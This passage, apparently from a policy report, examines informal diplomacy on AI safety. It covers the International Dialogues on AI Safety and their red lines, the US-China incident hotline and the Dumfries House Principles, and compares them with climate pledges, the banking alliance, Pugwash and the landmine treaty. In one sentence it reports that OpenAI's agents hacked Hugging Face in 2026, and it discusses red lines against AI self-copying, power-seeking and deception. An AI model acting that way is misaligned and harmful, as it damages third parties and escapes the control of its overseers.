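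The next step is to draft a joint text. Drafters remove whatever one side could not defend at home, leaving each participant with something to show officials. The last step is to brief people who were not in the room. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private conferences, held such a briefing on a discussion of AI and national security. According to its programme, invited guests joined in the library or on Zoom to hear the main findings and "conclusions (if any)", and then asked questions under the charity's confidentiality rule.

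### What makes a convener acceptable

Both sides must trust the host not to use the meeting against them. This rules out hosts that sell AI models, regulate the guests, or are seen by either government as working for the other. Organisers can reassure people by sharing the work with an institution from each country and alternating the venue. They also need enough standing to get busy people to come.

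Few actors in AI governance have both trust and standing. The experts Ebner and colleagues consulted considered researchers and civil-society groups the most trustworthy, but thought they lacked the power to shape outcomes. The experts ranked companies last for trustworthiness, despite their expertise and control over the models, because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. A trusted but little-known host can therefore gain a lot from a well-known partner.

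Britain has some advantages as a venue. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that the country was an early pioneer of AI and does not compete with the United States and China for leadership (WSOC-TV, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). Britain's position probably reassures American companies more than Chinese officials, who know that it is a close US ally.

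### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial talks between Western and Chinese AI scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened them with two Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The first four meetings each produced a public statement. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement and attended the Shanghai meeting. Bengio, Yao and Hinton have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

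| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Governments register models above a capability threshold; developers shut down systems that cross red lines and spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines on self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between states on model registration, incident reporting, warning thresholds and emergency plans; a framework for developers to demonstrate safety; research on verification |
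| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers before deployment; red lines that countries can verify; investment in AI that is safe by design |

The Beijing red lines were more precise than most government texts of the time because they described what an AI system must not do. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. But the statement did not specify who would decide when a system had crossed a line. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two governments could have disagreed about whether the damage was serious enough to count.

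These scientists fit the theory of epistemic communities better than the UN's experts do, because they openly share a policy goal. They were also unusually free to ask for expensive measures, since few of them would have had to fund the measures themselves. A company that accepted the Oxford statement, for example, would have had to move a large part of its research budget to safety.

### Other talks between Americans and Chinese

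The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua began in 2019 and focus on AI in national security. The ITU also mentions a meeting of American and Chinese experts in Thailand in 2024 and considers such forums most useful where official channels are constrained.

Companies have also taken part in unofficial talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, and large Chinese technology companies did not attend. The AI companies' staff therefore met people who could report to Beijing, but not the engineers who would have to adopt any shared safety practice.

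The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after the unofficial meetings. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at their summit in November 2023, and their staffs had many other reasons to want them, so the order of events is only weak evidence that the unofficial meetings prepared the way.

### Did any of the wording become official?

In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, a charity, says it convened a "pre-discussion" for the UK's November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park with Berkeley, Chinese participants and leading AI researchers. China and the United States then endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most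 capable models.

The scientists' Oxford statement also warned of catastrophe and called for international coordination, but both ideas were common by then. Its more distinctive proposals, such as compulsory registration and the one-third share for safety research, do not appear in the Declaration. The scientists published the statement a day before the summit opened, when governments had largely settled the Declaration's text. Any influence must therefore have come through private briefings, and there is no public record of what those briefings changed.

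The Beijing red lines may also have influenced the companies' promise at Seoul in May 2024 to set risk thresholds. The promise came two months after the red lines and uses a similar idea. But the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, which included their own thresholds, are a more likely source because companies had to accept the pledge.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Limits on military AI had been a subject of the Brookings and Tsinghua talks for years. The United States had already made a similar commitment on its own in 2022, so the unofficial talks could have contributed mainly on the Chinese side, where government records are hardest to obtain.

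### The incident hotline

After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, which is the clearest match between an unofficial proposal and a later agreement. The Venice statement had proposed incident reporting between states two years earlier. The experts in Ebner and colleagues' study rated incident reporting among the most feasible forms of cooperation, along with capacity-building and shared lists of risks, because governments can do it without revealing sensitive technical details.

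The official texts are very short. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses the term "AI". An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* points out that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would answer it.

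Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents when he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before the summit. The public record of the idea within government begins with that meeting. It does not show whether Bessent or his staff had read the Venice statement, spoken to anyone who attended such talks, or simply adapted the hotlines that rival powers already use for military crises. The last explanation is quite plausible, because the two governments also agreed during the visit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

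Bessent had already made his proposal when Bengio and Sam Altman asked the Security Council for better incident reporting on 23 September, so their speeches cannot have prompted it. Dario Amodei's essay calling for coordination with China appeared about a week before the New York talks and could have contributed. In November, Amodei praised the hotline in a footnote but did not claim credit for it.

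Trump said that AI took up little of his time with Xi, and that most of that discussion was about his decision to rename it. He also ruled out sharing American advances with China. The agreement covers a subject on which neither country had to give up an advantage, so it fits what the unofficial talks would lead one to expect, but it could also easily have happened without them.

### The Dumfries House Principles

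On 17 September 2026, a week before the US–China summit, King Charles III hosted AI executives, officials and civil-society figures at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) had reported plans for about 30 guests, but Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reported that around 60 attended. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and the Vatican's AI adviser Paolo Benanti. Buckingham Palace confirmed that China was represented but gave no details, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026).

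Charles is a head of state, but he can be treated alongside non-national actors because British ministers make policy, and he could not order a company to test a model or promise another country anything on his own authority. His influence came from being able to invite people to the talks. A royal official had said he would listen rather than give his views, though in his opening speech he asked the executives whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". He then left the others to hold the talks. The British government was also involved, as its AI minister attended in September and Prime Minister Andy Burnham came to the launch. The process therefore partly resembled Track 1.5 diplomacy, although a charity ran it.

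That charity was the Ditchley Foundation, which had also hosted the first International Dialogue. It prepared a draft charter before the meeting, according to a Sunday Times report cited in Le360's *En Écosse, Charles III réunit les poids lourds de l’IA* (2026), and then facilitated confidential discussions on the text for about eleven weeks. Starting from a draft saves time and lets the drafter influence what people argue about. The King said at the launch that there had been robust debate and some disagreement, but neither he nor Ditchley disclosed who had objected to what.

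Ditchley published the principles on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) summarises all ten:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked.
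5. Humans must remain responsible when the stakes are highest.
6. The principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for dignified work.
10. AI can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

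The detailed text is firmer than these headings. It says that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty must remain with humans, and that a person's approval must be more than a formality. It also says that red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. All three subjects appeared in some form in the Beijing statement of 2024. Ditchley hosted the first dialogue, so the text may have taken them directly from that statement, but by 2026 most lists of red lines included the same dangers.

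Press reports differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Ditchley calls the companies "participants". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none formally signed, and that royal sources saw the companies' attendance at the reception and help with drafting as signs of voluntary support. Freedom Bunker is not a strong source, but its account is consistent with Ditchley's wording.

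The principles create no legal duties for companies, so their legal position is clearer than LaCasse suggests. Ditchley says that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, and the text has no enforcement or reporting requirement. An auditor would also have little to check, because the principles contain no deadlines and most of them let companies decide what compliance means. The September White House accord at least led to dates for hiring auditors.

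Choosing participants with power seems to have affected what the statements say. The scientists at Ditchley Park in 2023 could demand that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety because the companies were not negotiating. At Dumfries House, the companies helped write the text, which asks them to invest more in safety but does not specify an amount. OpenAI's public representatives were its finance chief in September and George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in December, neither of whom builds models. Huang, who had rejected the idea of a coordinated pause, missed the December reception.

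The principles could still be useful if officials adopt parts of them. Burnham wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that the guests in December also included Ollie Ilott, who heads the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. British officials therefore know what the companies were prepared to accept in principle, which should help them write a first draft of the agreement.

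### The public calls of 2025

Scientists and campaigners have also tried to influence governments in public. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and make sure they could enforce them. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and more than 70 organisations signed it at the launch.

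A month later the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. (The White House later used "super intelligence" much more broadly, for AI in general.) The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the demand as partisan, although most of them gave up very little by signing.

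In the first official American response, two days after the red lines call, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. No government adopted the ban on superintelligence. With less than a month left before the red lines deadline, the Dumfries House text still treats international agreement on red lines as something for the future.

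Other governments moved closer to the campaigners' position in 2026. Their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models suggested an institution that would convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. This resembles a red line, except that crossing it would trigger a meeting instead of an automatic ban. But its sponsors acted after the Hugging Face hack, statements by AI companies' employees and Amodei's essay, which gave them more recent reasons to act than the 2025 petitions.

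The red lines campaign was easier for diplomats to use than the superintelligence statement. It called for an international agreement, a familiar diplomatic tool, by a set date, though it left governments to choose the exact limits. The superintelligence statement set two conditions but did not say who would judge whether developers had met them. Its simplicity probably helped it attract signatures and made it harder to turn into policy.

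### Objections to informal talks

Sceptics object that the people in these meetings cannot make their governments act on what they agree. A professor may agree to a red line that his government does not intend to respect, and both sides may mistake friendship between scientists for agreement between states. A survey by Ebner and colleagues supports part of this criticism, as respondents named a lack of political priority and legal authority among the main barriers to cooperation. More dialogue cannot create legal authority, and Ebner and colleagues present informal diplomacy as a bridge to binding rules rather than a substitute for them.

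The usual defence of convening people without power is that they can explore options more freely. This is persuasive when participants can reach officials afterwards, but much less so when they only publish a statement. Inviting powerful people does not ensure results either. The Dumfries House meeting did so and produced a text that requires very little of its participants.

Governments may also use talks to put off action. A minister who does not want to regulate can cite a dialogue as evidence of progress, and a company can cite a set of principles. Russell, who now leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House text but told the BBC that companies could not go on deciding alone what happens. He complained that governments offer companies tax cuts and data centres while those companies warn of existential risks.

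Defenders of these dialogues can answer that talks require few resources and that governments that want to delay can usually find other excuses. The main danger is that a dialogue replaces a law that would otherwise have passed. There is little sign of this between the United States and China, which were not close to a stronger agreement. The concern is more serious within the United States, because Congress can pass a law without Beijing's consent. Organisers can reduce the risk by setting a date to review what participants have done. The Dumfries House text sets no such date.

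The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can measure the effect of private meetings, because they leave few records, organisers have a reason to claim credit, and officials have a reason to present ideas as their own. Funders should not treat a lack of evidence as proof that a meeting failed, or treaty wording that resembles its proposals as proof that it succeeded.

### How process tracing could show influence

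Process tracing is a method for explaining a single decision by reconstructing the steps that led to it. A researcher first writes down several possible explanations, including some in which the unofficial talks played no role. The researcher then works out what records each explanation would have left behind before looking for any of them.

The talks could have influenced the hotline only if someone involved in them passed on the idea before Bessent proposed it in New York. Showing that this happened would not prove influence, because many other people had also suggested incident reporting by then. Stronger evidence, such as a Treasury memo that copies a paragraph from the Venice statement, would be close to conclusive but is rare. Failing to find any would prove little, since officials often pick up ideas in conversation.

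One dated document is stronger evidence of influence than a long list of loose resemblances, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds in favour of influence start at 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. A researcher multiplies these odds by how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the influence were real. A general similarity in wording might be twice as likely with influence as without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 2, or about 33 per cent. A copied paragraph might be twenty times as likely, which raises them further to 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. This multiplication works only if the second piece of evidence doesn't repeat the first.

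To determine what led to the hotline, researchers would need the drafts that American and Chinese officials exchanged, notes from any briefings by Track 2 participants, and separate interviews with negotiators on each side. If the first American draft dates from just after the July hack and mentions it, the hack becomes the leading explanation. If an earlier draft uses categories that experts developed in unofficial talks, the talks deserve much more credit. Both explanations could be true, because officials responding to a crisis may look for a proposal that others have already prepared.

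The Dumfries House process offers a better opportunity, because researchers can start before the outcome is known. Comparing Ditchley's draft charter with the published principles would show what changed during the negotiations. The G20 drafts would then show whether British officials borrowed the provisions on red lines or human decisions. To separate Ditchley's influence from the government's own plans, someone would need to record now what Burnham's officials already intended to propose in Manchester.

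## Comparisons with climate pledges and arms control

It will take years to learn whether the Dumfries House Principles influenced a treaty, or whether companies kept the promises in the White House accord. In climate policy and arms control, many deadlines passed long ago, so researchers can compare promises with what happened over a decade or more. They can also compare cities and companies that made a promise with similar ones that did not. This second comparison is hardly possible in frontier AI, because most leading Western developers have signed the same pledges.

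### What makes a comparison fair

A lesson from another field is more likely to hold for AI if that field resembles AI in how many parties have to act, how fast the technology changes, how much outsiders can check, and how much a party gains by breaking a promise. No older field matches frontier AI on all four.

| Field | Who has to act | Pace | What outsiders can check | Gain from breaking a promise |
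|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and company climate targets | Thousands of cities and firms | Years | Energy use and emissions, often self-reported | Lower costs |
| Banks' climate pledges | About 150 banks | Years | Loans, and some borrowers' emissions | Interest and fees |
| Nuclear tests and missile defence | Mainly two superpowers | Years | Explosions and large radars, from a distance | Military advantage |
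| Landmines | Most of the world's armies | Decades | Minefields and victims, but stockpiles less easily | A cheap defensive weapon |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies and mainly two governments | Months | Released models, but training only with access | A possible lead over every rival |

The small number of frontier AI developers is an advantage because outsiders can watch each of them and the chief executives can all meet in one room. The other differences mostly make AI harder to govern. A developer might hope to take over the market by skipping safety work, whereas a cement maker that misses its emissions target only saves some money. Climate targets also leave time to catch up after a bad year, but an AI developer can release a more capable model within months. The climate record therefore probably overstates how well AI companies would keep pledges that slow them down. It is a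 better guide to pledges that take little effort, such as publishing a report.

### Whether cities met their climate targets

The largest body of evidence on cities comes from the EU Covenant of Mayors, founded in 2008. More than 10,000 local and regional governments have joined and promised to go beyond the EU's targets for cutting emissions. They are supposed to submit an emissions inventory and a progress report every two years.

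Hsu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Performance determinants show European cities are delivering on climate mitigation*, compared how fast each of the 1,066 members with enough data was cutting emissions with how fast it needed to. They judged 643 cities, or 60 per cent, to be on track for their 2020 targets. The researchers' own summary, Carbon Brief's *Are European cities delivering on their climate commitments?* (2020), reports that cities promised an average cut of 24 per cent and had achieved about 15 per cent. The 60 per cent figure assumes that cities kept up the same pace after their last report, which for some was years earlier. Glasgow's rate, for instance, covers 2006 to 2012.

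The 60 per cent figure also leaves out most of the Covenant's members. In a follow-up study, *Predicting European cities’ climate mitigation performance using machine learning*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that only about 11 per cent of more than 9,000 signatories had supplied the two inventories needed to measure progress. Only about 7 per cent of all signatories were therefore known to be on track.

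To cover the rest, the follow-up study estimated emissions for more than 90,000 European localities from 2001 to 2018, using a machine-learning model trained on cities' reports and on public data such as population and mapped fossil-fuel emissions. Members that had reported at least one inventory cut emissions per person by an average of 1.3 per cent a year. Among members that had reported none, emissions rose by 0.2 per cent a year, the same as in places outside the Covenant.

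Reporting may not have caused the difference, because the cities that report tend to have started early and to have more experience. The estimates are also rough for individual places. Lyon's reported emissions were under 0.05 tonnes per person when the French average was 5.4, so some of the data behind the model was plainly wrong.

The two studies differ in their findings on ambitious targets. In the first, cities on track had slightly lower targets (about 23 per cent versus 25), similar to the climate experiment in Singapore, where players kept their pledges by promising little. In the second, which covers many more cities, members with ambitious targets cut emissions faster. National conditions also mattered. Carbon Brief puts the share of cities on track at 81 per cent in Spain and under 10 per cent in Germany, though 432 of the 1,066 cities cut emissions faster than their countries did.

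C40, the network behind the data centres pact, has a less encouraging record. *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?* (Lot, Goyal and Hoppe, 2025) followed 795 cities in OECD countries from 2002 to 2018, 43 of them C40 members. It compared the change in members' emissions after they joined with the trend in cities that had not joined, and found no significant effect. The estimates allow for a small benefit, but a cut of more than about 4 per cent of an average member's emissions looks unlikely. The emissions data comes from a global map based partly on night-time lights, so it could miss the effect of some local policies.

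In one analysis, cities' emissions fell in the year before they joined C40. Cities may have made cuts to qualify for membership, or C40 may have attracted cities that were already improving. Interviews about Copenhagen and Bogotá suggested that the network helped raise or maintain ambition but did little to get plans carried out when money or national politics stood in the way. C40 requires members to have a climate plan in line with the Paris Agreement and to report on it, which is much more than signatories to the data centres pact are asked to do.

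Regular reporting and demanding conditions for joining a club would probably be useful for AI too, but members that don't report couldn't be checked in the same way. Researchers could estimate a town's emissions from map data even if the town had reported nothing, but such data can't show whether a developer tested its model.

### Companies whose targets disappeared

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a company's direct emissions or those from its purchased energy. Of these companies, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 had stopped mentioning them by 2021 without disclosing the result.

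Some of the 320 had moved on to a more ambitious target. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome where a company had promised an absolute cut, and 63 per cent of those disappeared targets would have failed. Energy companies recorded only two failures, while about 39 per cent of their targets disappeared.

Missing the targets had few consequences. Only 26 of the 88 companies acknowledged the failure in their sustainability reports, and the media reported on only three. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, yet the companies had gained better ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced their targets. All three companies in the news had admitted failure, and shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did 4 to 6 per cent worse than expected around the time of the articles.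 Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the few companies penalised for missing targets are those that admit it.

Corporate climate targets disappeared more often in countries that required companies to disclose environmental data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure to succeed may see dropping a target as less damaging than missing it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have reported successes that would not have counted under stricter rules. Either way, a disclosure law needs a rule about abandoned targets, such as California's requirement that AI developers publish changes to their safety frameworks and give reasons.

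Companies are also struggling with the next round of climate targets. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Among those with targets for direct emissions, 58 per cent reported emissions that were flat or higher than in 2021. They may still meet their targets, but executives most often named cost and competing uses of capital as reasons they might adjust or delay them. AI is one of those uses, and Google's electricity demand rose 37 per cent in 2025 as it built more computing capacity.

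Outside checks have not solved the problem. In 2024 about seven in ten S&P 500 companies had an independent firm review their data on direct emissions and purchased electricity. Tonello notes that such a review confirms the data but does not establish that emissions are falling or that the target is achievable. Reported emissions also depend on the counting method. In 2025 Nvidia reported zero emissions from purchased electricity under a method that credits companies for renewable-energy contracts, and substantial emissions under one based on local power grids. The auditors that AI companies hire under the White House accord could likewise confirm that a safety process exists without determining whether it makes a model safe.

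The disappearing climate targets closely resemble the pause pledges that four AI developers had weakened or dropped by July 2026. Tonello's advice to separate technical corrections from retreats would help readers of AI safety frameworks, which companies also revise for good and bad reasons. The comparison is weaker when it comes to recovery, because a company that misses an emissions target can cut more the following year, but an AI developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

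### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks, including some of the world's largest, founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which closed four and a half years later. The UN Environment Programme's finance arm, UNEP FI, convened the alliance. The banks promised to bring the emissions linked to their loans and investments into line with net zero by 2050. Each bank was to set a target for 2030 within 18 months of joining, add targets for most carbon-intensive industries within 36 months, and publish its emissions every year. According to Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, the alliance grew to more than 140 members with over 40 per cent of global banking assets.

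These promises had clearer deadlines than most AI pledges, but they appear to have changed little. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used the European Central Bank's loan records to compare members with other banks. Compared with non-members, members did not reduce lending to the industries they had targeted, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2.6 per cent. They also did not finance more renewable power, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut emissions. Members' own environmental ratings improved after they joined. The study covers only the first years of a promise that runs to 2050, and its lending data comes from banks based in the euro area, so American members may have behaved differently.

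A bank that failed to report its progress could lose its membership, but Sastry and colleagues found no clear sanction for missing a target. Members also resisted stricter terms. In 2022 JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley threatened to quit the umbrella group for financial alliances unless it cut ties with a UN campaign that called for phasing out fossil-fuel finance, according to *Why a Net-Zero Pledge Nets Zero Progress*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. That October, the umbrella group stopped requiring its members to follow the campaign's rules.

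Pressure from American states began at about the same time. Fortune (2023) reports that 19 Republican attorneys general announced in autumn 2022 that they were investigating six large US banks' involvement with the alliance. In October 2023 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, opened reviews under a state law that forbids public contracts with companies that boycott the oil and gas industries. The Bond Buyer, a financial newspaper, explains that a bank could have lost the right to underwrite state and local government bonds in Texas.

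Goldman Sachs left first, in early December 2024. Wells Fargo followed about two weeks later, and the other four banks had left by early January. Paxton then closed his reviews. By January only three US banks remained, all much smaller, according to the trade publication ESG Dive. Wells Fargo later dropped its net-zero target for lending and its 2030 targets for individual industries, and a group of states then ended its investigation of the bank.

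Banks in Canada and Japan also withdrew. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to replace the alliance's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C with "well below 2°C" (*NZBA waters down ambition amid worsening outlook*, by the campaign group Market Forces, 2025). HSBC, Barclays and UBS left even after this change. On 27 August the alliance's steering group called a vote on ending membership altogether, and on 3 October the alliance announced that it would shut down immediately. Its guidance on setting targets remains available to banks.

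Opponents also accused the banks of breaking competition law. In *Climate and Antitrust* (2025), Veno, Kelly and colleagues consider most climate agreements lawful, partly because members decide for themselves how to meet their goals. They write that, as of May 2025, federal agencies had brought no case against such an agreement and no American court had ruled on one. The threat of litigation could still worry a bank. In a related dispute, Texas and ten other states had sued three large investment firms over their influence on coal companies, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

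The timing suggests that state pressure alone was not enough. The six large American banks stayed through two years of investigations and left only after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Currency argues that business reasons mattered more than politics, which is plausible because the 2030 targets were approaching and fossil-fuel lending was profitable. Both explanations fit an alliance whose members had little to lose by leaving. Membership had barely changed their lending, so they gave up only some good publicity and reduced their risk of lawsuits and lost contracts.

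Texas, a non-national actor, helped break up a UN-backed alliance by threatening to withhold its business. The US defence department used similar pressure against Anthropic's limits on military use. An AI coalition could be just as vulnerable if a large public customer turned against it. A pact to slow AI development would also carry more legal risk than the banks' targets, because it looks more like a limit on output. And an AI agreement could fail without a mass exodus. A joint pause by four developers might end as soon as one of them resumed work, whereas a banking alliance with 140 members survived for months after its largest American banks left.

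### The Pugwash conferences

Arms control is an older test of whether scientists can influence governments that distrust each other. The Pugwash conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in a Nova Scotia village to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as individuals, but many had access to officials at home. Jerome Wiesner attended a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser soon afterwards.

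In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because an underground test could look like an earthquake. Soviet leaders regarded the inspections as a cover for spying. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for visits. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy and offered to accept three automatic stations on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year.

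The letter is good evidence that the idea reached the top of the Soviet government within three months. It also shows how informal contacts can mislead. Khrushchev believed that American representatives, including Wiesner, had indicated a few inspections would be enough, but Kennedy replied that his government wanted eight to ten. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 left underground tests legal, so it didn't need inspectors or black boxes.

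Agreement on missile defence took longer. At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, American scientists argued that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, as was the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when US officials made the same argument to him in June 1967. A study group of American and Soviet scientists that grew out of Pugwash kept discussing the question, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

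*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, draws on Soviet archives and interviews to argue that such contacts helped change Soviet leaders' minds. One important document is a secret letter of July 1967 in which Andrei Sakharov, a senior weapons physicist, urged those leaders to accept the American proposal for mutual restraint. The letter does not prove that his argument came from Pugwash, whose meetings he did not attend.

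Historians have other reasons to doubt Pugwash's influence. Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders, wrote an early history of it, and participants are more likely to remember the occasions when officials listened. The Soviet state decided which of its scientists could travel, so a change in what they said abroad might have followed a change in policy rather than caused it. The Soviet government also had practical reasons to want a treaty. Its own missile defence system was expensive and not very effective, and the US Senate had narrowly approved an American one in 1969. The scientists probably helped Soviet leaders understand why limiting missile defences could serve them, but they didn't create the circumstances that made a limit attractive.

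For AI, the most useful precedent is the black-box proposal, in which experts from both sides worked on a verification problem that was blocking agreement between their governments. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety could do the same for training runs. The dispute over inspection numbers shows why they should record exactly what each side has and hasn't offered. But no instrument can yet identify a dangerous training run from another continent, as seismographs can with a large explosion. The weapons also belonged to the two governments that signed the treaties, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind private companies. The missile defence treaty came eight years after the 1964 conference, which is far longer than AI developers expect to wait for major advances.

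### The landmine treaty

Campaigners against landmines got a binding treaty in about five years, mainly by avoiding the governments most likely to block it. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They collected evidence from doctors and mine-clearers on how anti-personnel mines killed and maimed civilians long after wars had ended. UN arms talks in 1996 produced new restrictions but no ban, because they worked by consensus and any large military power could block one.

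That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Austria drafted a text, and a group of mostly small and medium-sized countries promoted it alongside the campaigners. Finnemore and Sikkink count about 60 supporting states by May 1997, roughly a third of all states, which is the share their theory associates with a tipping point. At the final negotiations in Oslo, delegates could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and did not sign when the others refused. In December, 122 countries signed.

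The Ottawa Treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Some non-members still changed their behaviour, but it is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed. The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in 1991, before the campaign for the treaty began, and in November 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine.

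In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. All five border Russia, which had used mines heavily in Ukraine, and their governments argued that they could no longer rule out a weapon that their most likely attacker was free to use. Norway also borders Russia but stayed. Members can leave after six months' notice, but a country at war remains bound until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave lawfully and instead announced a "suspension", which the treaty does not provide for.

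Binding rules do not guarantee that members will stay when their security is at stake. Still, the treaty bound all five countries for more than a decade, and they had to give formal notice and a public explanation before they could use mines again. The American banks had no notice period when they left their alliance.

The countries behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models could copy Canada's method for the landmine treaty and negotiate outside any forum where the United States or China has a veto. But a treaty without those two governments would be worth much less than the landmine treaty was. Each country that banned mines made its own land safer and took its own stockpile out of use, even if others refused to join. A country with no frontier developer has nothing similar to give up, although it could set conditions for access to its market. Campaigners would also find it harder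 to win public support before an AI disaster than they did for landmines, which had thousands of visible victims every year. A six-month notice period for withdrawal gives neighbours time to prepare for new minefields, but it would also give an AI developer time to plan its next training run and start it on the day the treaty stopped applying.
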